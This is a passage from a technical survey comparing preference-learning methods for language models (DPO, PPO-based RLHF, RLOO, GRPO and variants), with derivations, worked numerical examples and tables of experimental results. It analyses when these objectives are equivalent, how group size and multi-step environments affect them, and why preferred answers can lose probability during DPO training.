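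They state that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for every pair. The inequality does determine whether the optimal policy ranks a pair correctly, but the equivalence does not depend on it. Take the reference margin of −8 from the earlier DPO example, with $\delta r = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The RLHF-optimal margin is $-8 + 5 = -3$, so the optimal policy still favours the dispreferred answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 62% of judges choose $y_w$, and DPO minimises its expected loss at $\rho = 5$, which also gives a margin of −3. Both methods therefore reach the same policy even though the inequality fails.

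If the dataset instead has only one label for the pair, DPO keeps widening the margin beyond −3, as it does for any pair whose labels all agree, while RLHF with the correct reward model stops at −3. This happens regardless of how the reference model ranks the pair.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that weak gradients can keep DPO in the region where $\rho$ is positive but the policy still gives the wrong answer a higher probability. How serious this is depends on $\beta$. In the example, the policy's margin reaches zero at $\rho = 8$, where the factor $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ is 0.31, compared with 0.5 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the factor at that point would be 0.0003, and progress would almost stop.

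Su and colleagues argue that DPO does not target the RLHF optimum. DPO does target it with exact Bradley-Terry preferences, full coverage and an unrestricted policy, so their result can apply only where at least one of these conditions fails. Chen and colleagues show that without the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs can change the optimum. They also study training in rounds, where the new policy supplies the next pairs and updates the reference model. If the updates are aggressive and judges have cyclic preferences, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. With consistent preferences, it can collapse onto a few answers. A pairwise loss can therefore match the policy gradient at each step while training over many rounds remains unstable.

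### Experiments on data, loss and optimisation

Most comparisons between PPO and DPO change the source of the answers, the loss and the reward signal at once. The summarisation experiments of Gao and colleagues separate some of these changes. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO used a fixed set of human preferences, while iterative DPO, PPO and REBEL used new answers scored by a reward model. Iterative DPO reduced each reward difference to a preference label, while REBEL used the size of the difference.

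| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model | KL divergence, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 29.0 |

For the 2.8B model, replacing the fixed pairs with on-policy ones raised DPO's win rate by 9.4 points and more than halved its KL divergence from the reference model. Replacing its logistic loss on labels with a squared loss that uses reward differences raised the win rate by another 7.1 points. REBEL beat PPO by only 2.8 points, and by 0.5 points with a 6.9B model (78.1% against 77.6%, with the PPO figure taken from another paper). These results are consistent with most of PPO's advantage over DPO coming from on-policy answers and graded rewards, both of which REBEL keeps. However, the first comparison also adds a reward model, so the switch to on-policy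 pairs may not explain all of the 9.4-point gain.

Gao and colleagues compared the losses more directly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, training DPO on the same pairs that REBEL used in its first round. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO, but the unadjusted rates were 41.8% and 41.6%. The differences on other tests were also small, so the size of the reward difference seems to have mattered less here than in summarisation.

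Sun and colleagues used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, instead of human judges, both to label the training answers and to measure the final win rate against the supervised model. This removes any mismatch between the training labels and the test. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval prompts. "Squared" is the loss that matches the policy gradient on on-policy answers, and "sigmoid-type" is the loss based on preference probabilities. Both used four answers per prompt here, while DPO used two.

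| Loss and source of answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Squared, offline | 63.8% | 73.4% |
| Squared, on-policy | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Sigmoid-type, offline | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Sigmoid-type, on-policy | 77.9% | 85.5% |

On-policy answers improved results for both losses at both model sizes, by 2.7 to 11 points. But the loss that matches the policy gradient did worse than the sigmoid-type loss throughout, and at 70B it did worse than offline DPO. Sun and colleagues report that training with the policy-gradient loss became unstable partway through, while the sigmoid-type loss raised reward faster and KL divergence more slowly. The flattening of the sigmoid makes DPO a poor approximation to the policy gradient for large reward differences, but it may be an advantage in practice because it limits the influence of extreme rewards. The 70B results come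 from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The on-policy runs in the table could query the judge itself during training. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the offline preference data, the on-policy win rates fell to between 52% and 59%, far below offline DPO. The learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores dropped. The benefit of on-policy training therefore depended on having accurate rewards for the new answers. In another experiment, they trained in rounds and regenerated the offline data from the latest policy each time. The gap between on-policy and offline training narrowed, which is consistent with the age of the answers being part of the cause.

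*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) finds that optimisation can matter more than the objective. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even when the answers are on-policy, whereas improving an unregularised win-rate objective improves the win rate by definition. In theory this favours RLHF. In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, however, RLHF trained with PPO fell well short of the win rates that its optimal policy would achieve. On a dataset of assistant conversations, its win rate over the starting model was 66.7% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 62.1% at $\beta = 0.001$, although a weaker penalty should allow a higher win rate. Replacing the learned reward with the true preference probabilities made the results worse, so errors in the reward model were not the main cause. Across the objectives they tried, the final training loss predicted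 the win rate much better than the choice of $\beta$ or preference model did.

In the Pythia-2.8B runs described earlier, Wang and colleagues also measured the effects of updates that raise an answer's likelihood separately from those that lower it. In DPO, the updates raising preferred answers dominated at first, and those lowering dispreferred answers gradually gained influence. In PPO, only the positive updates moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative ones mainly supported exploration. The pairwise formula gives two answers equal and opposite weights, but their gradients can have very different effects on other text. The comparison used fixed pairs for DPO and fresh answers with token-level advantages for PPO, so we cannot tell from it which of the broken assumptions caused the difference. A direct test would compute PPO's gradient and the squared-loss gradient on the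 same fresh answers, turning on clipping, biased token weights and answer reuse one at a time.

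## Group-based and multi-step objectives

Group-based methods drop PPO's value network, which is often about as large as the policy. Instead, they sample several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the others. DPO also compares answers to the same prompt, but it uses the policy's own log-probabilities rather than rewards.

### RLOO, GRPO and ReMax

In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the current policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other $k-1$. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and group mean $\bar r$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

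$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The second form follows because the other rewards add up to $k\bar r - r_i$. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this derivation, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses it to show that subtracting the group mean leaves the gradient unbiased up to a constant factor. The mean cancels when one advantage is subtracted from another:

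$$A_i - A_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i - r_j)$$

For a fixed group size, the advantage gap between two answers therefore depends only on their own rewards.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also subtracts the mean, but then divides by the group's standard deviation $S$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac1k \sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}, \qquad A_i - A_j = \frac{r_i - r_j}{S}$$

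Every reward in the group affects $S$, so the gap between two answers also depends on the other answers' rewards. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation gives exactly GRPO's advantages, because the factor $k/(k-1)$ cancels. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, and its original form averages each answer's contribution over that answer's tokens.

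Gaikwad uses four answers, with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, to illustrate the dependence on the group. The first two rows below use these rewards, and the third replaces the last two answers with better ones. Each gap is between the answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.6.

| Rewards in the group | $S$ | GRPO gap | RLOO gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.438 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
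| 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.158 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Gaikwad rounds the second deviation to 0.45 and so gets a gap of 0.89, but this does not affect the argument. The two methods differ more clearly in the third row, where changing the other answers, with the group size fixed at four, nearly triples GRPO's gap but does not change RLOO's.

Opal nevertheless classifies RLOO with GRPO, on the grounds that group statistics enter the weights of both. Group statistics do enter each RLOO advantage, but not the gap between two advantages, which Gaikwad's GRPO example measures. RLOO's gap changes between groups of two and four, but by the same factor for every pair, so adjusting the learning rate can offset the change. By this measure, RLOO satisfies Opal's condition that weights depend only on the prompt.

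Neither method's overall objective is a function of a logit difference, though. Writing $g_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, the RLOO gradient for one group is

$$\frac1k \sum_i A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

This is the pairwise policy gradient derived earlier, averaged over all pairs in the group. GRPO multiplies the whole sum by $(k-1)/(kS)$. On a single group, ignoring clipping and length averaging, the two methods therefore move the weights in the same direction. When training combines several groups, those with a small $S$ count for more. Gaikwad's claim that GRPO's dependence on the batch is more than a rescaling of the gradient is true only in this case.

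ReMax samples one answer $y$ and uses as its baseline the reward of $\hat y$, the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token, so it needs neither a value network nor a group. The gradient is $(r(y) - r(\hat y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The weight is the difference between the two answers' rewards, but the gradient includes only the log-probability of $y$, so the two answers do not have equal and opposite weights. Gaikwad places ReMax outside Opal's framework, together with PPO-based RLHF.

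### What dividing by the deviation changes

Developers often use GRPO for mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose that $n_+$ of the $k$ answers are correct and $n_-$ are incorrect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the first GRPO step on the group is then

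$$\frac1k \sum_i A_i\, g_i = S\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad S = \frac{\sqrt{n_+ n_-}}{k}$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for the clipped objective and describes it as a contrast over all correct-incorrect pairs.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, has $S^2$ in place of $S$. In a group of eight answers, GRPO's coefficient is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. Dr. GRPO's coefficients are 0.25 and 0.11, so it gives the group with one correct answer relatively less weight than GRPO does. Bay and Yearick call $S$ the length of the update, but the length also depends on how much the two average gradients differ.

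Only the division changes the objective. Without it, the expected gradient on each prompt is the gradient of the success rate $p$. In the limit of large groups, the division makes training maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead, whose slope in $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small improvement on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable logit, and found that GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation confirms their formulas but leaves out the interactions between prompts that share a network.

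If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$, and Bay and Yearick estimate that it affects 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements.

The division can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a diversity bonus, so an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. The division moved the predicted end point by up to 0.19. With groups of four and eight, trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predictions.

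### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO works because it contrasts good answers with bad ones, as DPO does, and that it does not need large groups to estimate a baseline. The paper defines a loss as contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones, and proves that both GRPO with binary rewards and DPO meet this definition.

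The definition is much weaker than translation invariance because it lets each token have its own coefficient. REINFORCE with binary rewards and a constant baseline of 0.3 also fits it, with weights of 0.7 on correct answers and −0.3 on incorrect ones. The proof therefore does not show that GRPO's loss depends on the policy only through a margin.

Wu and colleagues then apply the idea to the smallest possible group, two answers per prompt, and call the method 2-GRPO. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. Otherwise both are zero. With binary rewards, these are the same advantages RLOO gives for a group of two, so 2-GRPO gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for the success rate, apart from the effects of clipping and length averaging.

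At the first step on such a pair, the gradient gives the two answers' average log-probabilities equal and opposite weights. As in SimPO, the weights on total log-probabilities are unequal if the answers differ in length. DPO's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair, while 2-GRPO gives every mixed pair in a fresh batch the same weight. After the first step, the loss involves importance ratios, so it fails the shift test. For one-token answers, the unclipped objective is half the difference between the two ratios. Ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 give 0.100, but raising both probabilities by a further 5% gives 0.105, although the log-probability margin is unchanged.

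Wu and colleagues also argue that subtracting the negative answer's gradient reduces variance if the two answers' gradients are positively correlated, and they suggest this will be true when one model generates both answers to the same prompt. However, independently sampled answers have uncorrelated gradients when the prompt and weights are fixed. The correlation can come only from variation between prompts, for example if some prompts produce large gradients in the same direction for both right and wrong answers.

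#### The experiments

Wu and colleagues compared group sizes of 2 and 16 on three small models, training on the MATH dataset or a 7,500-question subset of DAPO-Math. The table shows the average of their accuracy figures over five mathematics tests, each with 32 attempts per question.

| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training hours, 2 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
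| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO retained 98.1% of the performance of 16-GRPO with 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. The averages in the table imply that 2-GRPO kept about 94% of 16-GRPO's improvement over the starting models.

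The runs differed in more than group size. Every batch had 512 answers, but 2-GRPO spread them over 256 prompts rather than 32 and used a learning rate eight times as high. More prompts per batch can compensate for noisier estimates on each prompt, so the result supports small groups only when each batch includes more prompts.

In theory, the expected advantage of an answer with reward $r$ also differs, being $r - p$ in 2-GRPO and $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in GRPO with very large groups. Wu and colleagues derive both expressions and treat the extra factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as a design choice. But this factor varies between prompts, so changing the group size changes the objective as well as the noise. Comparing 2-GRPO with RLOO in groups of 16 would keep the objective fixed.

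Groups of two may work less well on hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 90% of groups of two contain no contrast between correct and incorrect answers, compared with 44% of groups of 16. Wu and colleagues respond that eight groups of two give as many chances of a correct answer as one group of 16. This is true when sampling budgets are equal, but their main experiment used equal numbers of epochs. Over ten epochs, 2-GRPO made 20 attempts at each question and 16-GRPO made 160. At a constant 5% success rate, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64% with 20 attempts and almost 100% with 160.

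Other experiments give less support to very small groups:

- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found rapid fluctuations in the training objective with groups of two, which larger groups reduced.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 learned most from a given number of distinct questions, but smaller groups were better when computing power was limited.
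- *Search-E1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Reducing the group from five to three lowered its score by 0.9 points, which the paper attributes to groups without both a success and a failure.

These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, since they mostly concern the effect of sampling fewer answers without adding prompts.

Wu and colleagues limit their analysis to binary rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that with graded rewards and a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward gap. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 1.0 and −0.2. RLOO with two answers would keep the size of the gap.

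### Token-level objectives: TDPO and RTO

Groups change how a method weights whole answers. Token-level methods work within an answer, but "token-level" can mean very different things. TDPO still computes one margin for each preference pair. Kruzhilov writes its loss as $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, where $M$ is the reference-relative margin minus a correction. For each answer, define the sequential KL divergence

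$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In TDPO's basic form the correction is $D(y_l) - D(y_w)$, so that

$$M = \rho + D(y_w) - D(y_l) = \big[q_w + D(y_w)\big] - \big[q_l + D(y_l)\big]$$

where $q$ is again an answer's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. TDPO is therefore an exact function of a score difference if the score is $q + D$, which is consistent with Opal classing it as reducible. As noted earlier, though, its loss can change while both answers' log-probabilities stay the same. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the preferred answer contains the first token. Its log-ratio at that position is zero, yet the position adds 0.19 to $M$.

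RTO (reinforced token optimisation) trains the policy with PPO, giving each token its own reward based on the log-ratios of a separate model already trained with DPO. The DPO stage depends on $\rho$, but the PPO stage uses a policy gradient that weights tokens individually. Gaikwad similarly distinguishes TDPO, whose loss uses a single margin for two complete answers, from RTO, which has a signal at every step that no single margin can summarise.

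### Why DPO survives the many steps of text generation

As in PPO, let each token be an action $a_t$, chosen in a state $s_t$ made up of the prompt and the tokens so far. DPO ignores these steps and compares finished answers. To see why this is legitimate, let $V(s)$ be the most reward, after KL penalties, that a policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. (PPO's value network estimates the corresponding quantity for the current policy rather than the best one.) The derivation of DPO's optimal policy applies at each step, with the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state in place of the answer's reward:

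$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - V(s_t)$$

In text generation the next state is certain, since choosing a token appends exactly that token. The expectation is then just $V(s_{t+1})$. Adding up the equations for all $T$ steps makes every intermediate value appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

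$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R - V(s_1)$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, and the value after the last token is zero. The remaining value, $\beta\log Z(x)$, cancels within a pair as before, so the reward difference equals $\beta\rho$.

In a simple example, answers have two tokens, each A or B, the reference model is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. The rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for both BA and BB. The value is 1.240 at the prompt, 1.434 after a first A, and 1 after a first B. The log-ratios for AA are $1.434 - 1.240 = 0.194$ and $2 - 1.434 = 0.566$, which sum to 0.760. For BA they are −0.240 and 0, which sum to −0.240. The two totals differ by exactly 1, which is also the difference between the rewards for AA and BA.

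The same equation explains how RTO can use a DPO-trained model as a source of token rewards. If that model is optimal, each token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the token's original reward plus the change in value it causes.

### What breaks in a random environment

An agent may search the web, run code or talk to a user between its own turns. Its trajectory then includes states that the policy does not determine. Adding up the step equations without assuming a certain next state gives

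$$\beta\, q^*(\tau) = R(\tau) - V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - V(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

where $q^*(\tau)$ is the sum of the optimal policy's log-ratios over its own actions in trajectory $\tau$. Each leftover term is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed. A lucky trajectory earns more than its actions deserve, and the leftover terms subtract the luck. They generally differ between two trajectories, so the reward difference no longer equals $\beta\rho$ for the optimal policy.

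Suppose an agent chooses between two tools, and the task then ends. The first tool yields a reward of 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 1. The second always yields 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the optimal margin in favour of the first tool is 0.5, and the optimal policy chooses it 62% of the time. If judges compare finished trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the first tool almost always when it yields 10, but only 38% of the time when it yields 0. On average they prefer it 44% of the time, so DPO converges to a margin of −0.24, which favours the tool with the lower expected reward.

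The DPO loss in this example still passes the shift test, because randomness in the environment does not change how the loss depends on the policy's scores. However, that randomness invalidates the argument that minimising the loss gives the RLHF optimum.

The squared loss from the previous section is more robust because it averages over chance outcomes. The average reward difference between the tools is $0.1 \times 9.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$, so the squared loss has its minimum at the correct margin. For longer trajectories, its gradient still equals the policy gradient if both trajectories come from the current policy, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the weights being trained. DPO does not average outcomes in this way because its sigmoid compresses the rare large win.

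#### Different starting states and discounting

Even in a deterministic environment, the difference $V(s_1) - V(s_1')$ remains in the optimal margin if the two trajectories start in different states. If one agent starts with an easy task of value 0.9 and another with a hard task of value 0.2, the optimal margin is the reward difference minus $0.7$, divided by $\beta$. A DPO loss that compares the two trajectories directly credits the first agent's actions with the advantage of its easier task.

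Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, multiplies the next state's value by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Summing undiscounted rewards and log-ratios then leaves a term $(1-\gamma)V(s_t)$ for each intermediate state, and these terms differ between trajectories, so they do not cancel. Multiplying step $t$'s reward and log-ratio by $\gamma^{t-1}$ before summing restores the cancellation, but the score is then a discounted sum of log-ratios rather than the log-ratio of the whole trajectory. With $\gamma = 0.9$, lowering the tenth action's log-probability by 1 lowers the score by only 0.39.

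### Preference training for agents

The simplest multi-turn version of DPO uses whole trajectories in place of answers. The training code should count only the tokens that the policy wrote, because the environment's responses have the same true probability under the policy and the reference model, so their probabilities cancel. If the code scores a search result as though the model had written it, the two models can give it different probabilities, and training will push the model to predict the search results in successful trajectories and not those in failed ones. Masking the environment's tokens prevents this but does nothing about the leftover values.

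Developers can also reduce the leftover terms by starting both trajectories from the same state, which removes the difference in starting values. Another option is to compare two actions by the average result of several continuations from each, so that luck affects the label less. With enough continuations, this approaches a comparison of expected rewards, but developers must be able to reset the environment to the same state many times. A learned value function could estimate the leftover terms directly, but it would bring back the extra network that DPO was meant to avoid.

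*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a theorem connecting trajectory-level DPO with a group method called K-GRPO, for binary rewards and updates without clipping. Under these conditions, the K-GRPO gradient follows the formula given above for GRPO with binary rewards, with trajectories in place of answers. Like the DPO gradient, it is a positively weighted average over success-failure pairs, and the paper concludes that the two methods are equivalent up to positive weights.

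The formula also holds in random environments, since the environment's responses add nothing to the gradient. But "equivalent" is too strong, because the weights determine how strongly each method favours the better tool. Suppose one tool succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Among pairs that use different tools and have one success and one failure, the first tool wins 60%, so trajectory-level DPO settles at $\beta\rho = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The KL-penalised reward objective settles at $\beta\rho = 0.1$, the difference in success rates. K-GRPO without a KL penalty does not settle at a finite $\rho$ and keeps pushing up the probability of the first tool.

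### Trajectory balance and the return to differences

One family of multi-step losses brings the margin back exactly. Trajectory balance comes from work on generative flow networks, which learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a reward. Applied to the KL-penalised objective, the loss for answer $i$ is

$$\Big(\log \hat Z + q_i - \frac{r_i}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat Z$ is an estimate of $Z(x)$ and $q_i$ is the answer's log-ratio. The loss is zero on every possible answer exactly when the policy is optimal and the estimate is correct.

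If $\hat Z$ is a separate learned quantity, the loss fails the shift test, because adding the same amount to every $q_i$ changes each squared error. But a developer can also estimate it from the batch. Let $u_i = r_i/\beta - q_i$, and set $\log\hat Z$ to the mean of these values over $k$ answers to the same prompt. The average loss is then the variance of the $u_i$, and a variance is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs:

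$$\frac1k \sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 = \frac{1}{2k^2}\sum_{i,j}(u_i - u_j)^2 = \frac{1}{2k^2\beta^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(r_i - r_j - \beta\rho_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the reference-relative margin of answer $i$ over answer $j$. For three answers with $u$ equal to 2, 1 and 0, the average loss is 0.67. Raising every log-probability by 1 changes these values to 1, 0 and −1. If $\log\hat Z$ is recomputed as the batch mean, the loss is still 0.67, but if $\log\hat Z$ is fixed at its old value of 1, the loss rises to 1.67.

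Differentiating through the batch mean does not change the gradient, because the errors around a mean sum to zero. On answers from the current policy, a gradient step on the trajectory-balance loss is an RLOO step with KL-penalised rewards, multiplied by $2(k-1)/(k\beta)$. RLOO computes its weights from the policy and treats them as constants. Differentiating the squared margins in the trajectory-balance loss gives the same weights.

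In text generation, every $u_i$ equals $\log Z(x)$ at the optimal policy, so that policy is still a minimum of the loss when the answers come from an older policy or a fixed dataset. In a random environment, the leftover value terms make the $u_i$ differ even at the optimal policy. These terms average out of the gradient at the optimum if the trajectories come from the current policy. But if they come from another policy, a random outcome at an early step can be correlated with the actions that follow it, and the loss may then move the policy away from the optimum.

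## What the gradient's form implies for a trained model

A loss that passes the shift test depends only on the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities, so minimising it does not determine how likely either answer becomes. Both answers can lose probability while the margin grows, and in experiments they often do. Raina and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the gradient's form that DPO changes a model mainly by adding one vector to its hidden states. The algebra does not establish this, so their argument depends on their measurements.

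### One equation for two probabilities

*C2-DPO* (2025) explains the problem by counting. Training has to set two probabilities for each pair, but a loss on the margin supplies only one equation. If the loss has a finite target $\rho^*$, as IPO and label-smoothed DPO do, every solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = e^{\rho^*}\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

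On a graph with the two probabilities as axes, the solutions form a straight line from the origin. If the right-hand side is 4, the probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.008 and 0.002, or any smaller pair in the same proportion. Ordinary DPO has no finite target, but its loss can also approach zero no matter how small both probabilities are.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this property "likelihood underdetermination" and points out that DPO does not correct it later in training. The weight on a pair, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, approaches zero as the margin grows. If the preferred answer has become unlikely by then, the loss provides almost no gradient to make it likely again.

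Underdetermination allows the preferred answer's log-probability to fall but doesn't explain why it does. Several papers had reported such declines before Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. The lost probability must go to other answers. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

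### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

Write $g_w = \nabla_\theta s_w$ and $g_l = \nabla_\theta s_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step on one pair moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta s_w \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta(s_w - s_l) \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

The margin therefore never shrinks, but the preferred answer loses probability whenever $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be longer. The part of the update that lowers the dispreferred answer's probability then lowers the preferred answer's probability by more than the other part raises it.

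A toy model with three one-token answers shows where the probability goes. The hidden state is a single number, and so is each answer's output vector, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". When "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$. Suppose the hidden state increases by 1 and the output vectors stay fixed.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
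|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The output vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, and subtracting the second from the first leaves a direction that favours "Yes".

The RLHF objective would reflect this change. If the rewards are 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", the expected reward falls from 0.70 to −0.42. As "Yes" became more likely, PPO would sample it more often and then lower its probability, provided the reward model scored it correctly.

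Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster when its output vector is more similar to the dispreferred token's, and when other likely tokens have output vectors that point along $e_w - e_l$. Their analysis also lets the output vectors change, which raises the preferred token's log-probability, so displacement occurs only when the other effects outweigh this one.

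They tested the prediction on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The OLMo-1B result for "No" over "Never" was one of several cases. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred and dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained probability |
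|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the drop does not reliably show how harmful it is. In the fourth row, Llama-3-8B almost stopped producing the exact token "Yes", but it switched to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing. The opposite answer gained probability when the two tokens had similar meanings.

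Razin and colleagues report similar findings with IPO and with models that had no supervised stage. The IPO result is expected because, on a single pair, its gradient lies along the same line as DPO's. IPO stops at its target, which limits how far it moves the model. In the toy model, a target of 1 would leave "No" at 0.28, while DPO would keep lowering it.

### Similar hidden states and long answers

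For longer answers, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Lowering the probability of a token in the dispreferred answer changes the output vectors along the hidden state at that position. This changes the logits at every other position in proportion to the inner product of the hidden states at the two positions, so it also affects the preferred answer if its hidden states are similar.

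Razin and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each answer's tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

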